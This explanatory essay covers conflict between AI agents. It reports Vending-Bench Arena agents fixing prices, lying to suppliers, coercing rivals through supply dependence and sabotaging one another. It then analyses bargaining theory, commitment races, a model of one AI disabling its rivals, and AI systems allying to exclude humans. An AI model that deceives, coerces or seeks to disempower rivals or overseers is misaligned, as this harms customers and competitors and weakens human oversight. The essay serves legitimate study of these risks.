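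Dependence begins as ordinary trade. An agent that negotiates well can buy drinks more cheaply than its rival can, then sell some to the rival at a price that suits them both. Models vary a lot in negotiating skill. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted, which leaves plenty of room for a deal between two such agents. The rival benefits at first, but it is in trouble once it has stopped looking for other suppliers and its vending machine is nearly empty.

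An example with invented numbers shows how supplying a rival gives an agent power over it. Agent A supplies its rival B at $1.50 a bottle. B's best alternative charges $1.70 and takes five days to deliver. B sells 40 bottles a day at $2.15, for a daily profit of $26. Now A threatens to stop supplying B unless B raises its price to $2.50. At that price most of B's customers would go to A's machine, leaving B with 15 sales and $15 in profit a day. If B refuses, it sells nothing for five days and then makes $18 a day with the new supplier. Refusing earns B more than obeying only if more than 30 days remain.

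A has this hold over B because switching suppliers would leave B with nothing to sell for five days, not because A's wholesale price is low. Without that gap, B would switch and make $18 a day instead of $15. B's cheapest defence is therefore a reserve. With 200 bottles in storage, enough for five days, it could refuse any such demand and lose nothing while it waited.

Even without a reserve, B can limit what A demands if it could earn enough elsewhere. With 300 days left, B should refuse any terms that leave it with less than $17.70 a day, because five days without sales matter little over that period. A more aggressive supplier would therefore also try to make B's alternatives worse. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 did something like this when it deliberately directed its competitors to expensive suppliers. The Arena makes this easier because some of its suppliers are dishonest, which makes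 a rival that delivers on time valuable. An agent that can't spot a scam is especially vulnerable. Opus 4.8 wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did.

The threat also has to be believable, since carrying it out costs A its wholesale profit. That loss might deter A in an ordinary market, but in a contest that ranks agents by relative profit, A may willingly lose some money if B loses more.

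If this counts as subordination, it is a narrow form. Anthropic reports the threat but not whether B gave in. If B did, A would control only B's prices, and only until B could restock elsewhere. A couldn't read B's notes or rewrite its instructions, and B kept its own money and machine. Still, A needed no special permissions and didn't break into anything. B had agreed to every sale leading up to the threat, and someone reviewing those sales one at a time would have had little reason to object.

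Andon Labs found Fable 5 planning the same tactic as the unreleased model, with the idea of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain."

### How much the prompt explains

The agents may only have been playing the game that the prompt set up, and they might not behave this way elsewhere. Andon told them to beat one another and threatened the losers with shutdown. They could report misconduct to management, but TechRepublic notes that every report in the July round got the same automatic reply and nothing happened. The agents also often knew that they were in a simulation. One Fable 5 agent reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

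Instructions affect how models behave. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI systems manage other AI systems. Explicitly telling the models not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But models differ in how readily they follow bad prompts. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to go along with prompts asking it to assert things it knew were false.

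The larger problem with blaming the prompt is that models in the same contest behaved very differently. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel and finished ahead of Fable 5, which proposed them all and came last. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of an earlier round in April that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was not a neutral commentator, but the results at least show that an agent could win in the Arena without such behavior, so the prompt didn't make it necessary.

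The same prompt may not be neutral for every model. Andon gives every model the same simple software and instructions to avoid favouring any of them, but its founders admit in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast episode, that a long prompt may still suit one model better for reasons no human can see. They were talking about performance, but the same could be true of conduct.

Opus 4.8 is the best evidence that training can change this behaviour. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had lied about refunds, formed cartels and used supply to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and found no instance of the other behaviours. The shutdown threat evidently didn't prevent this improvement, so Anthropic's training is a natural explanation.

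Training may have improved Opus 4.8's conduct, but the model was also a much worse shopkeeper. It often left its machine mostly empty, overpaid its suppliers and priced a Coke well above its competitors'. An agent with no stock to spare can't make others dependent on it, so Opus 4.8 may have behaved better partly because it couldn't do otherwise. Inability can't explain everything, since GPT-5.5 was better at the job and also behaved better, but Opus 4.8's weakness as a shopkeeper makes it a poor test of what training did.

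Opus 4.8's reasons for behaving well weren't very reassuring either. When it declined to do something unethical, Andon thought it was mostly afraid of the consequences. By contrast, Sonnet 4.5, an older model, turned down collusion on the grounds that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains".

The improvement also didn't last. Andon published its results for Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, and twelve days later it reported that Fable 5 had gone back to negotiating deceptively and planning to control supply. OpenAI's models also got worse. GPT-5.5 never colluded, but its successor GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cartel and then cheated on it. The models behaved differently under much the same pressure, which suggests that the prompt isn't the whole cause. But successive models differ in many ways, and these comparisons don't identify a change in training that reliably prevents the behavior.

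Developers' own tests can miss the problem. Anthropic judged Mythos 5, which has the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as Fable 5, to be roughly as well aligned as Opus 4.8, and it saw no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. It based those judgements on far broader testing than a vending machine provides. But when Anthropic published the Mythos Preview results, it acknowledged that its internal testing of long contests between agents was still limited. It also said it hadn't been able to give Andon the final model, which it expected to do at least modestly better.

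Mythos 5 also reached a truce in 98% of the fights over the Python backend. The same readiness to make deals with other agents may explain both the truces, which ended the sabotage, and the deals between sellers, which raise the price of a drink. If so, training a model to cooperate more with its peers could make the cartels worse, though nobody has shown this.

A cleaner test would keep the model fixed and change the rules around it. *House Rules*, a 2026 paper, presents Game of Agents, a testbed for such experiments that combines a poker tournament, a market in code and a public chat channel. Researchers can change how the agents score points, whether they can review trades, who pays and whose identity is visible. In the Arena, an obvious first change would be for management to act on complaints. Opus 4.8 turned down one offer to raise prices because it was "risky and probably against the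 rules", and accepted another after deciding that the rules allowed it.

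## When capable AI systems would fight and when they would bargain

The agents that fought over the Python backend wasted hours on sabotage before many of them realized they had no reason to fight. Much more capable AI systems might foresee the waste and still fail to settle, just as states with clever advisers go to war even though everyone involved knows beforehand that war is destructive. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops states from agreeing at the outset on a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, ask the same question about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

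### Why some deal should beat fighting

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want the same stock of computing power, worth 1 in total. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning everything and B has a 0.4 chance. Each also loses 0.1 by fighting, perhaps in destroyed hardware. On average, a fight leaves A with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and B with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A more than 0.5 but less than 0.7 is therefore better for both than fighting.

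In general, if A wins with probability p and the two sides would lose c_A and c_B by fighting, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so the more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal. A's strength determines where the range lies, but doesn't remove it. If A's chance of winning were 0.8 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, and B would have to accept less than if A were weaker.

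This result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize can be divided. The Python backend can't be. Fearon thinks that indivisible prizes seldom explain wars by themselves, because one side can pay the other off or the two can draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on avoiding conflict between very advanced AI systems, suggests a more elaborate lottery, in which two countries that trust the same war simulator let one simulated war decide who gets a territory.

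A lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. If A loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting, but it could still expect 0.5 from fighting. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives the example of two countries drawing lots for a holy site, where the loser has no reason to concede unless it is bound to.

### Private information and bluffing

A deal can also fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 while B thinks they are evenly matched, A won't take less than 0.7 of what is at stake and B won't take less than 0.4, so no split satisfies both.

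Fearon doesn't think this explanation goes far enough. Two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid a war by sharing what they know, but each also wants a good deal, and a party that seems strong or stubborn gets a better one.

Suppose A and B agree that A's chance of winning is 0.6, but A doesn't know whether the damage to B from fighting would be 0.1 or 0.3. B will let A have up to 0.7 before it fights if the damage would be 0.1, and up to 0.9 if it would be 0.3. A can safely demand 0.7, or it can demand 0.9 and risk a fight worth 0.5 to it. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that the damage would be 0.3, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average. A should therefore demand 0.9, even though it expects this to start a war 40% of the time.

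B can't prevent this by announcing that fighting would do it little harm, because it would say the same if the harm would be great. To be convincing, it has to do something that a reluctant fighter wouldn't risk. States mobilise troops for this reason, and mobilising can itself bring on the war.

Sometimes a party can prove its strength only by giving away its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once, partly because it had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses. Explaining to the Russians how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances.

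An AI system's past behaviour may not reveal enough either. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses situations in which several models of an agent fit the evidence equally well. For example, an agent whose threats have always worked has never had to carry one out, so no one can tell from its record whether it was bluffing.

Better negotiating skill won't remove the problem. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the parties have different information about the balance of power. They find that a party can benefit from taking a calculated risk of war even when the parties can write and enforce any contract.

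### Promises that no one can enforce

Two systems that know everything about each other can still fight if the balance of power is changing. Suppose the resources A and B want are worth 1 now and 10 later. B has a 0.4 chance of winning a fight now, but only a 0.1 chance later, because A is growing faster. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner keeps everything from then on.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 11 − 1 = 3.4. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 1 available now and 2 of the 10 available later, because A could then expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from fighting and won't accept less. Waiting is therefore worth at most 3 to B, so B attacks.

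A expects only 0.6 × 11 − 1 = 5.6 from this war. Both sides would do better if B took 1 now and 3 later, which would leave 7 for A. But once A is stronger, it can break the agreement and expect 8, so B has no reason to believe A's promise.

The figure of 3 depends on A giving B as much as it can without becoming worse off than if it fought. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes all the demands and takes everything saved by avoiding a fight. B would then get nothing later, so waiting would be worth only 1.

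B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger, not because it fears an attack. This can happen even if A is neither hostile nor deceptive, as long as A can't make a binding commitment.

If B's chance fell only to 0.2, waiting could be worth up to 4 and a deal would be possible. A rising party might therefore gain by giving away some of its new strength or by growing more slowly. The problem could be worse for AI systems than for states, because one successful training run might change a system's abilities much faster than industrial growth changes a country's.

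An advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the original example, with costs of 0.1 each, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does. A then needs at least 0.65 to hold back and B needs at least 0.4, which together exceed the total of 1 they have to divide.

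Repeated dealings can hold a cartel together, but they don't help the gunslingers, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause a war between states by itself. Europe's leaders, for example, had been living at peace before 1914 with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, and so makes other bargaining problems harder to solve. Software agents might be more exposed to this danger than states, since an agent that locks a rival out of a shared machine may leave the rival with no way to respond.

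### Programs that read each other's code

AI systems might be able to check each other's promises by examining each other's inner workings, which people can't do. Game theorists study an idealized version of this in which each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, discussed below, traces the idea to papers from the 1980s.

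In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither agent could do better by submitting a different one. Suppose each of the two agents on the shared server submits a program that waits if the other's code is identical to its own and floods otherwise. Both programs wait, so each agent completes 6 jobs. If one agent submits anything else, the other's program floods, and the agent that switched completes at most 2 jobs. Cooperation is now an equilibrium even if the agents meet only once and nobody enforces it.

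*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. It would also help agents collude when they ought to compete. Two sellers could keep prices high even on the last day of a contest, when a cartel would normally collapse.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that cooperate if they find a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. These programs don't need identical code to cooperate with each other, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

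Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that the two programs cooperate, although this looks circular because each program's cooperation depends on the other's. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can verify this, so by Löb's theorem the statement does have a proof, and the programs cooperate.

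The programs don't have to share a programming language to cooperate, according to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that different proof-based designs also cooperate with one another.

Such proofs seem hard to write for today's AI models, whose behaviour depends on billions of trained numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. Simulation may suit these models better. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one cooperates outright. If ε is 0.05, this chain has 20 levels on average. With three players, each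 simulation can start two more, and their number soon becomes unmanageable.

### Showing strength without giving it away

Clifton describes how inspection could also deal with private information. Each system makes a copy of itself. The copies examine one another and send back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. A system with a secret weapon could prove its chance of winning without revealing how the weapon works. It could also show its strength only if the other side first commits not to exploit what it learns.

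Clifton says his 2022 paper with DiGiovanni shows that systems able to disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium available, in which they waste nothing on fighting. These abilities would have helped Japan in 1904, which couldn't prove its strength without spoiling its plan. Baliga and Sjöström's warning still applies to parties that can't verify what they tell each other.

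AI systems that can disclose their strength will sometimes do so voluntarily. The strongest reveal theirs because this makes weaker systems give in. The next strongest then reveal theirs to avoid being mistaken for weak ones, and so on, until any system that stays silent looks weak. This reasoning can fail if disclosure would also expose a vulnerability.

Binding commitments would also solve the problem of changing power. A could alter its own code so that it had to leave B 3 of the 10 later, and let B check the change. The two could also merge, in a sense, by building a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If all of this worked, very capable AI systems would have much less reason to fight than states do.

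### Races to commit first

The power to make binding commitments creates a new danger. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

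Kokotajlo argues that agents which choose purely by expected consequences are bullies, because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and also cowards, because they give in to threats that they believe. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, even though they would collectively do better to think for longer first.

An AI system that can watch a rival closely may be able to stop it from making a dangerous commitment, such as giving up its ability to back down. But such a commitment only works as a threat if the other side can see it, so transparency also makes the tactic more attractive.

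Even commitments that aren't greedy can cause a war. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they differ slightly on what counts as bullying. One thinks fairness means the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

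Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have 12 servers to divide and get nothing without an agreement. A can use all 12, but B can use only 6. The Nash solution gives them 6 each, because 6 × 6 = 36 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 8 and B 4, which is two-thirds of what each could use. If A has committed to insisting on 8 and B on 6, their demands total 14 servers, so they can't agree and both get nothing. Both standards are reasonable, and each system will see the other as the aggressor.

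Kokotajlo argues that even such capable systems might be this foolish, because the pressure to commit early may lead them to do it before they are wise enough to see the danger. He also argues that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but that this may not carry over to AI systems, because people can't rewrite themselves to guarantee that they will carry out a threat and an AI system might be able to. His arguments show that the problem could arise, but not that it is likely, and he isn't certain that it is a big one.

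*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025, argued that superintelligent systems would avoid commitment races. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on a more modest claim, that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sets of demands from turning into a disaster.

Clifton lists several other ways to limit the damage. One, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is for an agent to sometimes accept an offer it considers unfair, but not often enough for the other side to gain from making it. In the server example, if A demands 8, B could accept slightly less than three-quarters of the time. A would then average under 6 servers, less than it would get by asking for 6. Some bargains would still fail, but the two wouldn't fight forever.

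Another proposal is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, so that it responds to threats against something unimportant just as it would to threats against what its principal cares about. A threatener could then target the unimportant thing instead, and people would lose little if it carried out the threat. Agents could also agree in advance to hold another round of bargaining if their commitments prove incompatible.

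### Choosing the same equilibrium

Incompatible standards of fairness are one case of a more general problem. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considers principals who each build an agent to act for them. The agents' interactions may have many equilibria, so two developers might each train a population of agents until its members treat one another fairly, and the two populations might still clash when they meet. Testing each population separately wouldn't reveal this conflict.

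To avoid conflict, agents also need compatible starting beliefs about one another. Suppose A threatens to destroy something worth 10 to B unless B pays 3. B should pay if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that A has committed to carrying out the threat. A expects B to put that chance at 50%, so A makes the commitment. But B puts it at 20% and refuses, and A carries out a threat that hurts them both. If A had known B's estimate, it would have had no reason to make the threat.

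Clifton suggests that the principals could agree beforehand on how their agents should bargain and form such estimates, at least when the stakes are high. Principals who can cooperate that closely might do better to build a single agent, but rival companies or governments may be willing to agree on a bargaining procedure long before they would agree to share one.

### Where transparency falls short

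Verification is the weakest part of the case for peace through transparency. B has to know that A is running the code it shows B, and that A has no other system hidden elsewhere. To simulate A, B needs a working copy of A, which B could also search for weaknesses. The copy might also behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation.

Clifton thinks AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. Even if they could make themselves more transparent, doing so might be slow enough to put them at a serious disadvantage against a rival that didn't. And some systems may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run simulations that take a lot of computation.

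Even if perfect transparency would bring peace, partial progress towards it could make matters worse. If threats become more credible before agents can reliably disclose information or coordinate their commitments, agents may make more threats and carry out more of them. Clifton says that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling supports this concern.

### Spite and agents that don't calculate

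Some agents may not mind the losses from conflict. Suppose that in the original example, A and B each count every unit the other loses as half a unit gained. The bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. If each cares about the other's loss as much as its own gain, the range disappears, because no deal can improve one side's relative position without worsening the other's.

Two agents are in that position when a contest rewards only relative profit, as the prompt in Vending-Bench Arena did. Clifton warns that training can have a similar effect if it selects agents for outperforming their opponents. He considers pure spite unlikely, but even mild spite leaves less room for a deal when the parties also have secrets or can't trust each other's promises. An unforgiving agent, which would rather punish a rival forever than accept less than it wants, poses a similar problem.

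The theory also assumes that agents maximise expected value, which current agents don't do reliably. It doesn't fit the fight over the Python backend very well, because none of the agents needed to hide its strength or feared becoming weaker later. A note explaining their instructions might have prevented much of the sabotage. The theory also doesn't explain why the losers of the tournament conceded, since nothing bound them to the result.

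## How a lead could let one AI system disable its rivals

A system that is far enough ahead of its rivals may not need to bargain with them. Suppose the leading system has a large goal that other powerful systems could obstruct. A rival is easiest to stop while it is weak, and if the leader waits, the rival may overtake it and attack. The leader therefore has a reason to disable its rivals early, even if it isn't hostile to them and doesn't value power for its own sake.

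The argument applies only to some agents. An agent that has to fix a bug by Friday gains nothing from preventing a competitor's existence next year, and an agent that refuses to harm others won't attack however much it would gain. Most of today's agents have small, short tasks. (A small task isn't a guarantee of restraint, though, since the agents with the Python backend locked one another out over a few hours' work.)

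### The lag-attack-defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein express the argument as an inequality. They use "AGI" only for systems that plan strategically and seek power. Each system's takeoff starts when it comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that hasn't yet put up a defence.

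Lag time is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. Attack time is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time is how long the follower needs to prepare against one. The leader prevails if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

The length of the takeoff doesn't appear because it is the same for both systems, so it delays the attack and the defence equally.

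For example, suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the follower is 51 days behind. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes on day 100, one day before the follower's defence is ready, so the leader wins and the outcome is unipolar.

Now suppose both systems have less computing power, so that an attack takes 150 days and a defence 75. The lag is still 51 days. The defence is ready on day 126, 24 days before the attack, and both systems survive. Slowing both sides by the same proportion helps the follower here because attacks take longer than defences, so the slowdown delays them by more days.

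The follower's developers could also fix security flaws before its takeoff ends. If that saved 10 of the 50 days in the original example, the defence would be ready on day 91 and the attack would fail.

If an attack takes less time than a defence, the leader wins however small its lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue from cybersecurity research that this is likely. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have time to find one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. The defender is safe only after finding nearly all the flaws. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides invest little, but defenders may gain it as investment grows.

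*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) draws a less certain conclusion about how AI will change the relative speed of attack and defence. Many steps in a cyberattack are hard to speed up. Programs already scan networks automatically, attackers who use phishing have to wait for somebody to fall for it, and stolen files can't travel faster than the network allows. Defenders can also slow an attacker down by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting transfers or locking accounts, and attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

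Nobody has measured any of these times for an AGI, so the estimated probability of a unipolar outcome depends almost entirely on what one assumes. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrations, someone who expects a lag of months and an attack time of days should give that outcome a probability of at least 92%. In another, where the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defence 3, the probability is about 0.3%.

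### Eight assumptions

The simple version of the model makes eight assumptions:

1. The leader can only attack or pursue its other goals, and the follower can only defend or pursue its other goals.
2. Both act automatically, attacking or defending as soon as they can.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two systems.
5. An attack always succeeds against a system with no completed defence and always fails against a system with one.
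6. The systems interact only once.
7. Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
8. They can't avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four and mostly leave the rest for later work.

If the systems don't act automatically, the leader has to decide whether an attack is worth the risk. Suppose it values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 40 and a failed attack at 20. An attack with probability p of success is worthwhile if

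100p + 20(1 − p) > 40,

which means that p has to be more than 0.25. If retaliation made a failed attack worth −60, p would have to be more than 0.625. If trade with the rival made peace worth 80 and a failed attack were still worth 20, p would have to be more than 0.75. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leader to value victory far above the alternatives, so they think it will usually attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They think the follower will almost always defend, because it loses so much if it is caught undefended.

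The outcome changes little if the leader can defend and the follower can attack. A follower can beat a leader that is preparing a defence only if the follower's attack time plus its lag is less than the leader's defence time. In the original example, the follower would need 151 days and the leader only 50, so the follower could not win this way. The follower also risks being disabled while it is still planning its attack.

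Uncertainty about who is ahead has a larger effect. With the same numbers, a system that thinks it has an even chance of being the leader can succeed at most half the time against a rival that defends itself. If it turns out to be the follower and the rival attacks, it will have spent its time planning an attack instead of a defence. Both systems therefore have more reason to defend.

Adding more systems also discourages attacks, because a leader has to defeat all of them to achieve a unipolar outcome. If it had an 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals, and these chances were independent, it would defeat all five only about 33% of the time. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks, and any of the other systems might attack it first.

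Some experimental evidence suggests that a larger group doesn't necessarily make agents cautious. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language-model agents played war games. In the two-agent baseline games, about half the wars had one attacker and half had two. In the multipolar games, 51 of the 65 wars had more than one attacker. Some of this increase is expected, because more agents could attack in the same period. The count also leaves out games that stayed peaceful, so it can't show whether adding agents makes war more likely. Letting the agents communicate reduced simultaneous attacks, and a single agent more often started the wars that remained.

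The model assumes that the systems cannot bargain, and the advice drawn from it depends on that assumption. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving each system less information about its opponents' capabilities, so that a leader is less confident of winning. But if the systems can make and keep deals, secrecy can cause a war by preventing them from agreeing on terms.

### How long leads last

The release dates of AI models are the best available evidence of how long rivals take to catch up with a leader. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with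 a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

If an attack takes 100 days and a defence 50, the leader needs a lead of more than 50 days, so a typical lead of seven weeks, or 49 days, would be slightly too short. If an attack takes a week, a typical lead would be more than enough. The data show that leads have become short compared with GPT-4's, but not whether they are short compared with the time an attack would take.

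Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag also varies by test, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

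The same gap can look longer or shorter depending on how it is measured. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months rather than four. Closing a lead can also take longer than the lead itself, because the follower may progress more slowly than the leader did. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up, partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, as advances spread to it from the leader. Cutting either by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time.

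Release dates are an imperfect proxy for lag time for several other reasons. Developers have models before the public does. Anthropic, for example, has reported that a research version of Claude made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis while still unreleased. Sometimes the new top model comes from the same developer as the old one, as when OpenAI's o3-pro overtook o3, so no competitor has caught up. No model leads in everything, either. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index and mathematics but not software engineering. Software engineering would probably be more useful than mathematics to an AI system trying to disable its rivals.

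Above all, these dates compare products that people control, while lag time in the model is the gap between two systems that each act autonomously to gain power. No one knows whether that gap would resemble the gap between product launches.

A lead could be much more damaging to the follower if progress speeds up near the end of a takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom in which one project starts with a six-month lead. It takes nine months to reach the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. By then, the follower is still three months away from having an AI that drives most of its own improvement.

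In the lag-attack-defence model, a completed defence works no matter how much more capable the attacker is, so this acceleration has no effect. That is hard to believe when the attacker is a superintelligence and the defender is not far above human level. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that in a more detailed model, the chance of success might depend on the two systems' relative abilities. A six-month lag could then matter much more in one month than in another.

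In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thinks several competing systems are more likely than a single dominant one. He argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that hardware is physically hard to scale, and that the gaps between competitors are narrow. The release data support the claim about narrow gaps for now. The other two claims are predictions about systems nobody has built, and they would have to hold even when AI systems do most of the work of improving themselves.

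### Three systems and two possible allies

With three or more systems, the strongest can still lose if its rivals ally against it. Suppose three systems have strengths of 45, 30 and 25, and the stronger side always wins a fight. The leader can defeat either rival alone, but together they beat it by 55 to 45. Any two of the three can defeat the third. If the leader had 51 of the total strength of 100, no alliance could stop it.

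Suppose any two allies can seize resources worth 100 and divide them. The systems of strength 30 and 25 agree to take 50 each. The leader, which would get nothing, offers the weakest system 60 and keeps 40. The system of strength 30 is now left out, so it offers the leader 50 and takes the other 50. The weakest system then has a reason to make its own offer, and the bargaining can go on indefinitely.

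No division is stable, because two of the systems could always get more by allying with each other. To prevent this, each of the three possible pairs would need to receive at least 100, so the pairs' totals would add up to at least 300. But each system belongs to two pairs, so those totals always add up to 200. Game theorists say such a game has an "empty core". The leader's extra strength doesn't help it in this bargaining, because any two systems are enough to win.

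The analysis so far assumes that allies keep their promises. If they can't be trusted, each system has to consider what its partner would do after they win. Once the two smaller systems have destroyed the leader, the one with strength 30 can destroy the one with strength 25. The leader would also turn on whichever rival had helped it. The weaker member of any alliance would be the next victim, so it should refuse to join unless it will receive enough of the loser's resources to match its partner. All three systems may therefore survive, even though any two could eliminate the third. The smaller two still have a reason to defend each other, because if one were destroyed, the other would face the leader alone.

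Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, study a similar problem among groups of people who disagree about whether AI's present or future harms matter more. Their model helps explain why parties facing a common threat gain by uniting and why the threat gains by dividing them. The leader in the example can defeat its two rivals one at a time if it persuades one of them to stay out of the fight for long enough.

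An alliance also takes time to form. If the leader can disable one rival before the other notices, the rivals' combined strength of 55 won't help them.

### Alliances against people

People could also join these alliances. If AI systems have different goals, people might try to turn them against each other, for example by rewarding each one for reporting the others. Thane Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail even if the systems had no loyalty to each other.

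In his main analogy, two industrial nations that hate each other both want to colonise a tribe's land. The tribe offers to help one nation against the other, but the nations' representatives meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. The first nation brings up the tribe's offer in these negotiations, first as a hint and then as a bargaining chip, until the second nation finds out about it and makes a better offer. In the end the nations cooperate at the tribe's expense. The tribe couldn't take part in the meetings that settled its future, though nobody excluded it out of special malice.

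Ruthenis thinks AI systems would have the same advantage over people, because they could negotiate much faster and in more detail. A person who checks in once a day could miss thousands of offers and counter-offers. AI systems might also find it easy to agree on an alliance that excludes people, because if they instead joined people in excluding one AI system, any of the others could be excluded next.

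A reply to Ruthenis argues that any systems partly aligned with human interests might instead unite around protecting people, as the Allies united around democracy in the Second World War. The misaligned systems might then form their own alliance in response. Ruthenis's scenario assumes that none of the systems cares about people for their own sake, so his argument is weaker if even a few powerful ones do. A system may also be harder for a rival company's system to inspect than for its own developers, who can examine it from the inside. But a faster, private channel between the systems would still give them an advantage over the people trying to divide them.

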